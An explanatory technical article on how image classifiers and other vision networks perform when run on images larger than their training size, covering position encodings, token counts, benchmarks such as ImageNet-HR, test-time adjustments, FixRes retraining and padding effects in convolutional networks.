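# Length and resolution extrapolation in vision models

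## What changes when an image model is given a larger image than it was trained on?

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture as input, usually to name what it shows, or produces a picture as output. Most image models are trained on pictures of one size. For classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list, that size is often 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a phone photograph. Resolution extrapolation means running a trained model on pictures larger than any it was trained on, with no further training. Models often perform worse on these larger pictures. DeiT-S, a widely used classifier trained at 224 pixels, correctly labels 79.9% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for testing classifiers. Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, found that its accuracy drops to 41.2% on the same photographs at 896 pixels.

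The weights were identical in both runs, so the loss must come from how the network handles the larger input. That depends on the network's design, and most of the research covers four designs.

### Four kinds of network

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter applies the same weights at every position and produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and later layers slide more filters over those maps. The filters work on an image of any size, and a larger image gives a larger map. He, Zhang and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* that early networks needed a fixed input size only because they ended in fully connected layers, which hold a separate weight for every entry of the map. They solved this by pooling the map into a fixed number of bins whose size scales with the image. In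 the simplest case, a single bin covers the whole map. Networks that end this way accept images of any size, including ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. According to Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 map and a 448-pixel image to a 14 by 14 map, then averages either one into a vector of 2,048 numbers.

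The vision transformer introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches and multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to produce a vector called a token. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² tokens. The model adds a class token, whose final state feeds the classifier, and passes all the tokens through a stack of layers in which they exchange information by attention.

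Attention resembles a lookup in which every entry contributes a little. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The attention score between tokens i and j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The softmax function then turns each row of scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

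The weights in each row are positive and sum to one, however many tokens there are. Token i's output is the weighted sum of all the values. Every layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

All of this works for any number of patches N, except the position encoding. Attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues add to each token a learned vector for its place in the grid. These vectors form a table with one row per patch and one for the class token, which makes 197 rows for a 224-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches. A larger picture has patches with no row in the table. The usual fix is to interpolate the trained table over the bigger grid, much as software enlarges a small photograph. Some other encodings calculate position from coordinates and need no table, but they can also fail on larger grids.

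A state-space model also works on tokens, but it reads them in order and carries a running state. If x_t is the token at step t, h_t the state and y_t the output, then

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t  and  y_t = C h_t

where A, B and C are matrices. The new state is a linear function of the old one. In Mamba, the version behind many image models of this type, the network recomputes these matrices in part from each incoming token, but the update stays linear in the state. Since a picture has no natural reading order, the designer has to choose one. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Mamba*, flatten the patches into a row and scan it forwards and backwards, while *VMamba* (2024) describes a model that scans along four routes. The recurrence itself runs for as many steps as there are tokens. Vision Mamba nevertheless adds a learned table of positions, and with it the transformer's difficulty.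 VMamba has no such table.

A nonlinear recurrent network carries a state in much the same way but updates it with a nonlinear function at every step, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). The GRU and the LSTM are the best-known kinds. The difference matters when a task requires tracking information exactly over many steps, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that many networks with linear updates, including Mamba, fail to learn such tasks for strings of arbitrary length, unlike standard nonlinear networks. In vision, a recurrent network can read a series of small crops, or glimpses, instead of the whole grid of patches. The amount of computation in the glimpse network from *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (2014) can be set independently of the image size.

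### Four meanings of "larger"

Researchers use "larger" for four quite different changes. The table applies to a network with patches of fixed width.

| Change | Apparent object size | Token count | Detail in the image | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same scene, sampled more finely | rises | rises | rises | unchanged |
| More of the scene, at the same pixel density | unchanged | rises | unchanged for each object | may rise |
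| A small image, merely enlarged | rises | rises | unchanged | unchanged |
| A task with more items or steps | unchanged | unchanged, unless the canvas grows too | unchanged | rises |

Apparent object size is the number of pixels an object spans in the image the network receives, and it depends on preprocessing. A typical test pipeline resizes a photograph until its shorter side has 256 pixels, then crops the central 224-pixel square. In the camera model of Touvron and colleagues, an object's apparent size is r = k · K · r₁, where K is the shorter side after resizing, r₁ is the object's real size divided by its distance from the camera, and k is a constant close to one that reflects the camera's field of view. The crop size does not affect it. Resizing to 512 pixels and cropping to 448 therefore gives the same scene with every object twice as wide in pixels. Resizing to 256 and keeping a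 256-pixel square gives a slightly wider view in which objects stay the same size.

Sampling a scene more finely is awkward for any network whose filters or patches have a fixed width in pixels, because each one covers less of the scene. With 16-pixel patches, a dog 112 pixels across in a 224-pixel-wide image covers 7 by 7 patches. When the image is 896 pixels wide, the same dog covers 28 by 28 patches, and each patch holds a small area of fur where it previously held an ear.

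Enlarging a small image spreads each object over more patches but adds no information. If a 224-pixel crop is stretched to 896 pixels, each 16-pixel patch contains what used to be a 4 by 4 block of pixels. To distinguish enlarged images from natively large ones, Bruce tests each model on enlarged crops, on originals resized to the target size, and on a subset of photographs whose originals have full detail at that size. Many test collections don't allow this comparison. ImageNet had no test set of natively large photographs until *LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) introduced one with 5,000 photographs at 1,024 pixels. The paper used new photographs because stretched images would have mixed the effect of size with the effect of interpolated pixels.

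Research on length generalisation studies a different problem, which is whether models can solve tasks that need more steps, or contain more items, than any in training. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) scatter switches over a canvas of 1,200 by 800 pixels and test whether models can tell if the number of pressed ones is odd or even. They train on 2 to 10 switches and test on up to 20, so the problem can get longer while the canvas stays the same size. They vary image resolution separately, but note that it interacts with length, because the same number of switches lie further apart on a bigger canvas. In another of their tasks, finding one target letter among distractors, the canvas grows with the number of letters to prevent overlap, so a failure there could come from either change.

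### Counting the tokens

Image size affects a transformer or state-space model mainly by changing N, the number of tokens. The values of N below assume 16-pixel patches and exclude the class token.

| Image width and height | Grid of patches | Token count | Relative to 224 pixels | Attention scores per head, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 1 | 38,416 |
| 384 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 2.9 | 331,776 |
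| 896 | 56 × 56 | 3,136 | 16 | 9,834,496 |
| 1,024 | 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 20.9 | 16,777,216 |

The last column grows with the fourth power of the image width and accounts for most of the added computation. Zhu and colleagues calculate that one attention layer takes 4ND² + 2N²D operations, where N is the number of tokens and D is the length of a token vector. The state-space scan takes 8NDS, where S is the size of the state, 16 by default. For D = 192, the width of their smallest model, going from 224 to 896 pixels multiplies the operations by about 97 for attention and by 16 for the scan. At 1,248 pixels, or 6,084 tokens, they found that Vision Mamba ran 2.8 times faster than DeiT and used 86.8% less graphics memory. These figures do not measure accuracy at that size.

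A model can also take a larger image without using more tokens. Fuller and colleagues mention using larger patches, or moving the patch window in longer strides and skipping the pixels in between. *Self-supervised vision-langage alignment of deep learning representations for bone X-rays analysis* (2024) describes an encoder that started from a transformer with 16-pixel patches at 224 pixels. At 336 and 448 pixels, it either kept the patch size and interpolated the positions, which gives 441 and 784 tokens, or enlarged the patches to 24 and 32 pixels, which keeps the count at 196. The model was then trained further, so this was not extrapolation. Larger patches need less computation, but each token has to summarise more of the image. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their base-size model from scratch with both patch sizes, 32-pixel patches took 55 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations)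 of pre-training and reached 80.7% on ImageNet, while 16-pixel patches took 224 exaFLOPs and reached 84.2%.

Raising the token count without changing the image helps to separate the causes of failure. This can be done by moving the patch window in shorter strides, so that patches overlap. With a stride of 8 pixels, a 224-pixel image yields 729 tokens. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that shortening the stride alone lowers the accuracy of most of the six ImageNet classifiers tested, so extra tokens can evidently do harm even when objects stay the same size. The result does not show how much of that harm comes from attention and how much from positions, since the denser grid also needs position vectors that the model did not learn in training.

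### Running, and running well

A network that accepts images of any size will produce an output at any size, with no error when the output becomes unreliable. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted in the original Vision Transformer paper that the model can process sequences of any length that fits in memory, but that the trained position embeddings "may no longer be meaningful" for larger images. The method used to resize the embeddings also matters. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), which introduced DeiT, reports a significant loss of accuracy from bilinear interpolation without further training. Averaging neighbouring vectors produces vectors with a smaller norm, which the rest of the network has not adapted to.

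A moderately larger image can improve accuracy. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels on several image sizes. Its accuracy rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Transformers vary in how they respond to larger images. In *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021), the smallest DeiT's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.2% when its input grew from 224 to 384 pixels, while that of a similarly sized model with a different position encoding rose from 73.4% to 74.2%.

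Sequence models can also accept longer inputs than they were trained on without handling them well. *M²RNN* (2026) trained networks on sequences of length 128 to track three objects through repeated reshuffling. A network with a linear update, which can in theory represent the task, was nearly perfect up to length 256 but failed on longer sequences. A GRU kept at least 99.5% accuracy up to length 512.

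For image generators, size refers to the output. *UltraImage* (2025) defines extrapolation as producing images larger than those the model was trained on, without retraining it. Two large generators, Flux and Qwen-Image, still produce an image when pushed past their training size, but they repeat content across the canvas and lose texture.

The common alternative is high-resolution fine-tuning, a short further training run at the larger size. DeiT's standard recipe is to train at 224 pixels and fine-tune at 384. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, a score obtained that way does not measure extrapolation, and it can differ considerably from the score without fine-tuning. Fuller and colleagues trained a base-size transformer with a learned position table at 224 pixels for 150 epochs (passes through the data), and it scored 79.5% at that size. It scored 79.0% when run directly at 384 pixels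 and 81.5% after five more epochs of training at 384.

Those five epochs of fine-tuning take little compute next to the original 150 epochs of training, but extrapolation is still useful because fine-tuning has to be repeated for every target size and takes longer as the size grows. Each of Fuller and colleagues' training runs took about three days on one consumer graphics card. The same run at 1,024 pixels would take two months if training time grew in proportion to the token count, and attention makes it grow faster than that. Fuller and colleagues also expect models that extrapolate well to fine-tune better, since they start from a lower error, but their data support this only weakly. Their position encoding, LookHere, extrapolates much better than RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. On the ImageNet validation set, LookHere led RoPE by 0.93 points at 224 pixels and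 by 0.97 after fine-tuning at 384. On a second test set, its lead shrank from 1.36 points to 1.30.

Extrapolation saves on training only. A 1,024-pixel image still means 4,096 tokens every time the model runs.

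## How is performance beyond the training size measured?

Researchers train a model at one image size, test it at several larger sizes without changing its weights, and plot accuracy against size. For classifiers, this is usually top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's first choice of label is correct. Most recent studies train at 224 pixels and keep the patches 16 pixels wide, so larger images produce more tokens. *SeqPE* (2025) tests up to 672 pixels, and *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues, 2026) tests up to 1,024.

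Testing across a range of sizes matters because the model that does better at the training size can do worse at larger ones. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) tests an addition to attention called VIOLIN at sizes from 144 to 512 pixels. One version does slightly worse than the standard model at the training size of 224 pixels but better at larger sizes.

Older studies of convolutional networks used other experimental designs. Touvron and colleagues trained models at several image sizes, from 64 to 384 pixels, and tested them at several sizes, which helps to separate the effect of a large image from the effect of an unfamiliar size. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) compares each model's accuracy at its default test size with its accuracy at the best of eight sizes between 64 and 768 pixels. Tests of length generalisation work in the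 same way but vary the number of items or steps instead of the image size.

### Three ways to make a larger test image

Bruce makes larger test images in three ways, which are easiest to follow for DeiT-S at 896 pixels. At its training size, the model's standard preprocessing shrinks a photograph until the shorter side is 248 pixels, then keeps the central 224-pixel square.

- An enlarged crop starts from that 224-pixel square and stretches it to 896 pixels.
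- A resized original starts from the photograph itself. The preprocessing scales its shorter side to 995 pixels and keeps the central 896-pixel square.
- A native-detail image goes through the same steps as a resized original, but only photographs with at least 995 pixels on the shorter side qualify.

All three routes show the same part of the scene, with the same token count and the same apparent object size. They differ in how much real detail the pixels hold. Bruce's results for DeiT-S on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images are:

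| Image width and height | Tokens relative to 224 pixels | Accuracy on enlarged crops | Accuracy on resized originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 1 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| 320 | 2.0 | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| 448 | 4.0 | 72.4% | 75.8% |
| 640 | 8.2 | 55.9% | 64.0% |
| 896 | 16.0 | 31.3% | 41.2% |

DeiT-S loses 48.6 points on enlarged crops, even though stretching an image removes nothing that the model could see before. The test can't isolate the cause, because enlargement changes the number of tokens, the content of each patch and the position vectors all at once, as Bruce acknowledges. The 9.9-point gap between the two columns at 896 pixels is roughly how much this model gains from the extra detail in the original files.

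That detail is limited because most ImageNet photographs are small. Only 4,257 of the 50,000 validation images have full detail at 448 pixels. At 640 pixels, 1,019 images do, and at 896 pixels, 448 images do, from just 196 of the 1,000 classes. More than 99% of the "resized originals" at 896 pixels are therefore partly stretched too, so 41.2% is not DeiT-S's accuracy on true 896-pixel photographs. The native-detail subset gives a closer measure of that accuracy but is too small for precise estimates. When Bruce measured how much a test-time correction helps DeiT-S at 896 pixels, the 95% confidence interval was 0.8 points wide on the full validation set and 8.5 points wide on the 448 native images.

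A benchmark's name does not reliably indicate whether its images were upsampled. For example, *Atlas* (2025) introduces High-Resolution ImageNet-100, which has images of up to 4,096 pixels, all upsampled.

### ImageNet-HR

Fuller and colleagues collected ImageNet-HR to avoid stretched test images. It has five photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all cropped by hand to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Nearly all come from Flickr and Unsplash, but the team used a general web search for classes such as "oil filter", which had too few suitable pictures on those sites. In each of five rounds of checking, they reviewed every image for which a strong or a weak classifier's prediction differed from their label. They also consulted someone with wildlife expertise and gave some images more than one label. For example, a tusked Asian elephant fits both "tusker" and "Asian elephant".

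The set has only 5,000 images, so at an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 1.1 points either way, compared with 0.35 for the 50,000 validation images. Results for single classes are unreliable because each class has only five images, so one image changes a class's accuracy by 20 points.

ImageNet-HR is easier than ordinary ImageNet. A transformer with a learned position table scores 88.3% on it at 224 pixels, against 79.5% on the ImageNet validation set. Fuller and colleagues attribute the high scores to less ambiguous labels, since they kept only images whose labels they were sure of. Hand cropping may also have helped, if it framed the objects better than an automatic central crop would. Scores on the two sets are not comparable, but the way a model's accuracy changes with resolution on ImageNet-HR shows its response to real detail.

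### Shrinking the image back

A model trained on 224-pixel images can process a 1,024-pixel photograph if the photograph is first shrunk to 224 pixels. This needs no new method and reduces the input from 4,096 tokens to 196. When performance is plotted against resolution for resized copies of the same images, this baseline is the leftmost point, and extrapolation is worthwhile only where the curve rises above it.

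Compared with shrinking images to the training size, extrapolation helps classifiers over a narrow range. Fuller and colleagues tested ten position encodings on ImageNet-HR, and eight of them did better at 320 pixels than on the same photographs shrunk to 224. None did better at 512 pixels or above. The best encoding at 1,024 pixels, a version of LookHere, scored 80.5% there and 89.5% on the shrunken images. Papers on extrapolation tend to lead with the margin over rival methods at the largest size, but a method can have a large margin and still do worse than shrinking the images. Øhrstrøm and colleagues report a lead of 10.5 points over the next-best encoding at 1,024 pixels, but their model scores 5.7 points lower there than at 224.

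Tasks that depend on small details have more to gain from higher resolution than classification, where 224 pixels are enough to recognise most of the objects. *ILIAS* (2025) tests whether a model can find other photographs of one particular object among millions of unrelated images, and gives higher scores when the right photographs rank near the top of the results. A base-size version of SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores 9.1 at its training size of 224 pixels and 14.1 at 384, then falls to 10.2 at 512 and 6.1 at 724. The stored images are at most 500 pixels on the longer side, so testing at 512 and 724 stretches them without adding detail. For image generators, the matching baseline is to generate a smaller picture and then enlarge it, as *Back to Basics* (2025) does.

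### Gains and losses behind an average

A model's accuracy can stay flat on one test set as resolution increases while changing on others. The RoPE model that Fuller and colleagues trained scores 80.4% on the ImageNet validation set at 224 pixels and 80.5% at 448. Over the same range, its accuracy rises from 13.0% to 17.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and falls from 32.5% to 24.7% on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

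Object size accounts for some of this. Fuller and colleagues used human-drawn boxes around the object in each picture to compare how accuracy changed for objects of different sizes. Small objects gain the most from extrapolation, and large ones tend to lose. The extra patches give the model more detail on a small object, but they only cut an object that already filled the frame into smaller pieces. The team thinks small objects also explain the gains on ImageNet-A, though they base this on looking through the images and did not measure it. A model's average curve therefore depends on the mix of object sizes in the test set, and a curve from centred web photographs may not carry over to street scenes or satellite images.

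As the images grow, the predicted labels also shift, and all the models in the study predict "bakery", "church" and "tights" too rarely and "mobile home", "threshing machine" and "sports car" too often. These results come from the first 5,000 validation images, about five per class, and the paper shows the classes with the largest changes. In a sample that small, some of the 1,000 classes would show large changes by chance. The agreement between models is some evidence of a real shift, but it is weaker than it seems because every model was tested on the same few images.

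### Settings that change with the test size

Some studies test the same model unchanged at every image size, and others adjust it for each size. This choice can affect results more than the method being tested. Sinusoidal encoding, for example, describes each patch's position with fixed sine and cosine values. Training at 224 pixels covers positions 1 to 14 along each side, but a 1,024-pixel image has positions up to 64. A researcher can use the new positions as they are, or multiply every position by 224/1,024 to fit them into the range seen in training. Øhrstrøm and colleagues report both versions. Fuller and colleagues interpolate the sinusoidal vectors, and for RoPE and ALiBi (which lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two patches) they retune one parameter at every test size.

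| Accuracy at 1,024 pixels | Øhrstrøm and colleagues, nothing changed | Øhrstrøm and colleagues, positions squeezed | Fuller and colleagues, adjusted for each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 9.3% | 56.0% | 53.7% |
| RoPE | 42.3% | 59.8% | 51.4% |
| ALiBi in two dimensions | 59.1% | 53.9% | 63.6% |

The ranking differs between columns. ALiBi leads RoPE by 17 points when nothing is adjusted at test time and trails it by 6 when the positions are squeezed. The best adjustment also depends on image size. Squeezing lowers RoPE's score by up to 0.8 points at sizes up to 512 pixels but raises it by 17.5 at 1,024. The first two columns come from the same trained models, so they differ only because of the test-time choice. The third comes from a shorter training run in a different codebase, which also contributes to its differences from the other two.

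Both policies are reasonable. Leaving the model unchanged shows how it performs when someone simply feeds it a larger image, and retuning it shows how well a careful engineer could make it perform. But a study that adjusts one method and not its rivals does not compare them fairly. Fuller and colleagues found that the benefit of tuning varies by method. At 512 pixels, it adds 2.1 points for ALiBi, 1.3 for RoPE and 0.15 for one version of LookHere.

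Any such setting also has to be chosen using images outside the test set, or the score will be too high. Fuller and colleagues hold back the last 1% of the ImageNet training images and tune on those. Bruce takes 20 validation images per class, chooses the setting on ten and reports accuracy on the other ten.

### Building a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires training both methods with the same code, giving each the same tuning budget, and choosing every test-time setting on held-out data. Fuller and colleagues come closest to this standard. They trained ten encodings in one codebase, with eight configurations for each: two kinds of data augmentation (random alterations to the training images), two learning rates, and two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The 80 runs took about 240 days on one graphics card.

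The tuning budget matters because the differences between methods are often small. For the learned position table, the best of the eight configurations scored 2.1 points above their average at 224 pixels. The best runs of the six encodings other than RoPE and LookHere are within 0.8 points of one another. Tuning a new method carefully while running an old one on default settings could easily produce a gap larger than 0.8 points.

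Øhrstrøm and colleagues used one set of training settings for every encoding, which takes less compute than tuning each one separately. Their 80 runs give this choice some support, since the same configuration came out best for all ten encodings. But that configuration used the higher of the two learning rates and the stronger of the two weight decays, so some encodings might have done better with settings beyond those tried. Comparisons also need to control for model size. The new encoding from Øhrstrøm and colleagues adds 11.1 million parameters to a model of 86.4 million, so they retrained the rival models with a matching number of parameters. Its lead at 1,024 pixels then shrank from 10.5 points to 9.6.

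Short training limits what these results can show. Fuller and colleagues trained for half as long as Øhrstrøm and colleagues. They also ran each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much scores vary between identical runs. Short runs may also favour methods with built-in spatial rules. In a separate test of whether individual patches carry the right label, Fuller and colleagues found that models with other encodings could match LookHere's ability only after much longer training.

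Studies of public models usually have one checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) for each recipe, so a model's curve reflects that checkpoint and its training as much as the architecture. DeiT-S and AugReg ViT-S are both transformers with 22 million parameters, 16-pixel patches and a learned position table. They differ mainly in training, and AugReg's recipe included a larger collection of images. At 224 pixels, DeiT-S scores 79.9% and AugReg ViT-S scores 81.4%. On enlarged crops at 896 pixels, Bruce measured 31.3% for DeiT-S and 48.5% for AugReg ViT-S.

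## Why do convolutional networks lose accuracy at new image sizes?

Convolutional filters slide over an image of any size and need no table of positions, yet a convolutional network's accuracy still depends on image size. Touvron and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately at five sizes and tested each version, unchanged, on ImageNet at sizes from 64 to 480 pixels:

| Training size | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 288 | Tested at 384 | Tested at 448 | Tested at 480 |
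|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 42.4% | 23.8% | 13.0% | 9.7% |
| 128 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.6% | 65.8% | 63.9% |
| 160 | 40.1% | 71.2% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 73.8% | 71.5% | 70.2% |
| 224 | 29.4% | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| 384 | 12.6% | 48.0% | 70.5% | 75.2% | 78.2% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Each network is most accurate on images somewhat larger than those it was trained on, and loses accuracy as test images get larger or smaller than that. At a test size of 224 pixels, the network trained at 160 even scores slightly higher than the one trained at 224.

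### Training crops enlarge objects

Accuracy peaks above the training size because preprocessing differs between training and testing. In training, the standard pipeline picks a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and resizes it to the training size, which gives the network more varied data. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph and keeps the centre. The random rectangle is usually much smaller than the photograph but is also resized to 224 pixels wide, so the training pipeline zooms in.

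The camera model of Touvron and colleagues, which gave the size of objects in a test image, also gives the size of this zoom. Let σ be the square root of the fraction of the photograph's area that the random rectangle covers. For a square photograph, the apparent size of an object is

r_train = k · K_train · r₁ / σ  and  r_test = k · K_test · r₁

where K_train is the width of the training crop, usually 224 pixels, and K_test is the shorter side of the photograph after resizing for the test, usually 256. Dividing one by the other gives

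r_test / r_train = σ · K_test / K_train

Take a dog that spans half the width of the photograph. At test time it is 128 pixels wide. In training it is 112 pixels wide if the rectangle takes in the whole photograph and 224 if the rectangle covers a quarter of the area. With the smallest rectangle, where σ is 0.28, it would be 400 pixels wide, and only part of it fits. The pipeline draws the area fraction uniformly, so the average value of σ is

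(2/3) · (1 − 0.28³) / (1 − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71

Multiplying by 256/224 gives about 0.81, which the paper rounds to 0.80, so an object at test time is on average about four fifths of its size in training. Enlarging the test image by 1/0.80, or 1.25, cancels the difference and turns 224 pixels into 280. The network trained at 224 pixels was most accurate at 288, the closest size in the experiment.

Touvron and colleagues tested this explanation by training on crops of a fixed size, without the random zoom. The network trained at 224 pixels then scored 74.6% when tested at 224 and 75.2% at 256, so the gain from a larger test image shrank from 1.4 points to 0.6. The zoom accounts for most of the gain, though apparently not all of it. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points between 224 and 440 pixels without the zoom, compared with only 0.4 points between 224 and 448 with it. Much of ResNet-50's tolerance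 for larger images therefore seems to come from training on objects of many sizes, not from the sliding filters.

In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of the same crops at once. Compared with networks trained at a single size, it was more accurate at 224 pixels (72.6% versus 71.0%) and less accurate at 96 (61.8% versus 62.6%). The zoom in training crops explains both differences. Adding small images lowers the average object size in training, bringing it closer to the size in a 224-pixel test, while adding large images raises the average, moving it further from the size in a 96-pixel test.

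Standard practice now allows for the mismatch between object sizes in training and testing. The recipe in torchvision, a widely used software library, trains ResNet-50 on 176-pixel crops and tests it at 224, after resizing the shorter side to 232. If the random rectangles cover the same range of areas as before, the average ratio of test to training object size is 0.71 × 232/176, or about 0.93. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (Morlier, Léonardon and Gripon, 2025) used this recipe with training crops of 64 to 176 pixels and again found that accuracy was highest when test images were larger than the training crops.

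### Averaging over a larger map

Changing the image size also changes the distribution of values that reach the classifier, which learned its weights at 224 pixels. ResNet-50's final averaging step covers 49 entries per map at 224 pixels, 196 at 448 and only 4 at 64. The preceding layer replaces negative values with zero, so an average is exactly zero only when all its entries are zero. This is much more likely with 4 entries than with 49, and an average over 4 entries is also more likely to be extreme. Touvron and colleagues found that going from 224 pixels to 64 raised the share of zeros among the averages from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels there are fewer zeros than at 224, and the values are bunched more closely together.

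Touvron and colleagues tried two ways to correct this shift by mapping the new distribution back onto the old one, but neither consistently improved accuracy. The first rescaled the averages with a single formula for all channels. Accuracy at 448 pixels was 76.5% with it and 76.6% without it. (The main text includes a claim of limited improvement, but the figures in the appendix show none.) The second matched each channel separately before the averaging. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points at 64 pixels but lowered it by 0.7 at 288 and 0.9 at 384. Restoring the overall spread of the numbers evidently does not restore the information that the classifier needs.

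### Retraining the last layers

What did work was a short training run at the new size that changed only the end of the network, a method known as FixRes. It retrains the classifier and the last batch normalisation layer. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a map:

y′ = γ · (y − μ) / √v + β

Here μ and v are a mean and variance that the network accumulated during training and then holds fixed, while γ and β are learned. If a new image size changes the typical values of y, the stored μ and v no longer match them.

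| Training size | Test size | No retraining | Classifier retrained | Classifier and last normalisation retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 64 | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| 224 | 288 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| 224 | 384 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| 224 | 448 | 76.6% | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| 128 | 224 | 75.7% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 448 | 65.8% | 72.3% | 73.0% |

Retraining only the last layers at the test resolution is fine-tuning, not extrapolation, but it helps show where the accuracy is lost. Everything before the last normalisation layer stays frozen, so any accuracy the method recovers had been lost to a mismatch at the end of the network. It recovers 7.2 points for the network trained at 128 pixels and tested at 448. The fine-tuned network still scores 4.1 points lower at 448 than at 224, and that remaining loss must come from the frozen filters, which now process objects several times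 larger than most of those in training. The method also saves training time. Training at 224 pixels and retraining the last layers at 384 took 151.5 hours on one graphics card and reached 79.0% accuracy, while training at 384 pixels from the start took 348.5 hours and reached 78.2%.

In 2020, Touvron and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional classifiers in which bigger networks train on bigger images. The accuracy of the smallest, B0, rose from 77.6% at its training size of 224 pixels to 79.3% at 320. The gains shrank as the networks grew, and B7, which trains at 600 pixels, gained only 0.1 points, about the same as the random variation between identical training runs. On ImageNet-V2, a separate test set collected to detect overfitting to the usual validation images, B0 gained 2.3 points, but B7 and B8 lost 0.3 and 0.2. The retraining also added label smoothing,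 which softens the training targets, so some of the small networks' gain may be unrelated to image size.

Wang and colleagues addressed the problem of stored statistics by training one network on five image sizes from 96 to 224 pixels, with shared filters and a shared classifier but separate batch normalisation parameters for each size. With MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, separate normalisation beat shared normalisation by 1.7 points at 224 pixels and 2.3 points at 96. Shared statistics are an average over all the sizes, so they fit the smallest and largest sizes worst. Separate normalisation increased ResNet-50's parameter count only from 24.4 to 24.6 million.

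Interpolating between the two neighbouring sets of parameters maintained accuracy well at test sizes between two training sizes. All the tests used images between 96 and 224 pixels. A 448-pixel image has no larger training size to interpolate from, so it is unclear whether the approach would help with extrapolation.

### Padding at the border

Filters share their weights across the image, but a 3 by 3 filter centred on a border pixel extends beyond the picture. Most networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which keeps the feature maps from shrinking at every layer. This zero padding also marks the border, and later layers can spread that information inwards until a unit's output depends partly on its position.

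Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained networks contain position information. They froze a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer on its features to produce a horizontal gradient, a map whose brightness depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so the content of the image doesn't help predict it. The rank correlation between the output and the correct map was 0.93 on photographs and 0.99 on plain white images. With raw pixels as input, the same small layer reached only 0.01. Islam and colleagues traced the position information to zero padding, and *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that padding with zeros adds more of it than padding with reflected, repeated or wrapped-around pixels.

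Networks can keep position information even when each map is reduced to one number. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) describes a network with a single convolutional layer, followed by taking the maximum over each map, that perfectly classifies a patch's location in the image. Its filters use the border so that their response to the patch falls outside the image for some locations. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) argues that networks encode position in the channels, which averaging leaves intact.

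In a 224-pixel image, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge. In an 896-pixel image, 56% of the picture is further than that from any edge, so any border signal the network learned to use will be missing or different there. It is an open question how much this reduces accuracy. Islam and colleagues ran their networks only at 224 pixels and measured the signal, not its effect on larger images.

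*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that image size also determines whether a network uses its padding equally on all sides. ResNets shrink their feature maps five times with filters that move two pixels at a time. If a map's height and width are even, these filters don't reach the padding on the right and bottom, so only the zeros on the left and top enter the calculation. All five layers use the padding equally only if the image's height and width are each one pixel more than a multiple of 32. At the usual 224 pixels, all five use it unequally, and the learned filters become lopsided.

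Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers at 225 pixels, adding one row and one column of constant value that carried no information. Accuracy rose in all five, by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Padding both sides equally may not explain the whole gain, because the extra pixel also enlarges ResNet-50's final map from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8. Padding had a larger effect in a traffic-light detector they examined, which gave a clearly visible light a score of 7% when the light fell in a band near the top of the image, and a high score when they shifted the scene up or down.

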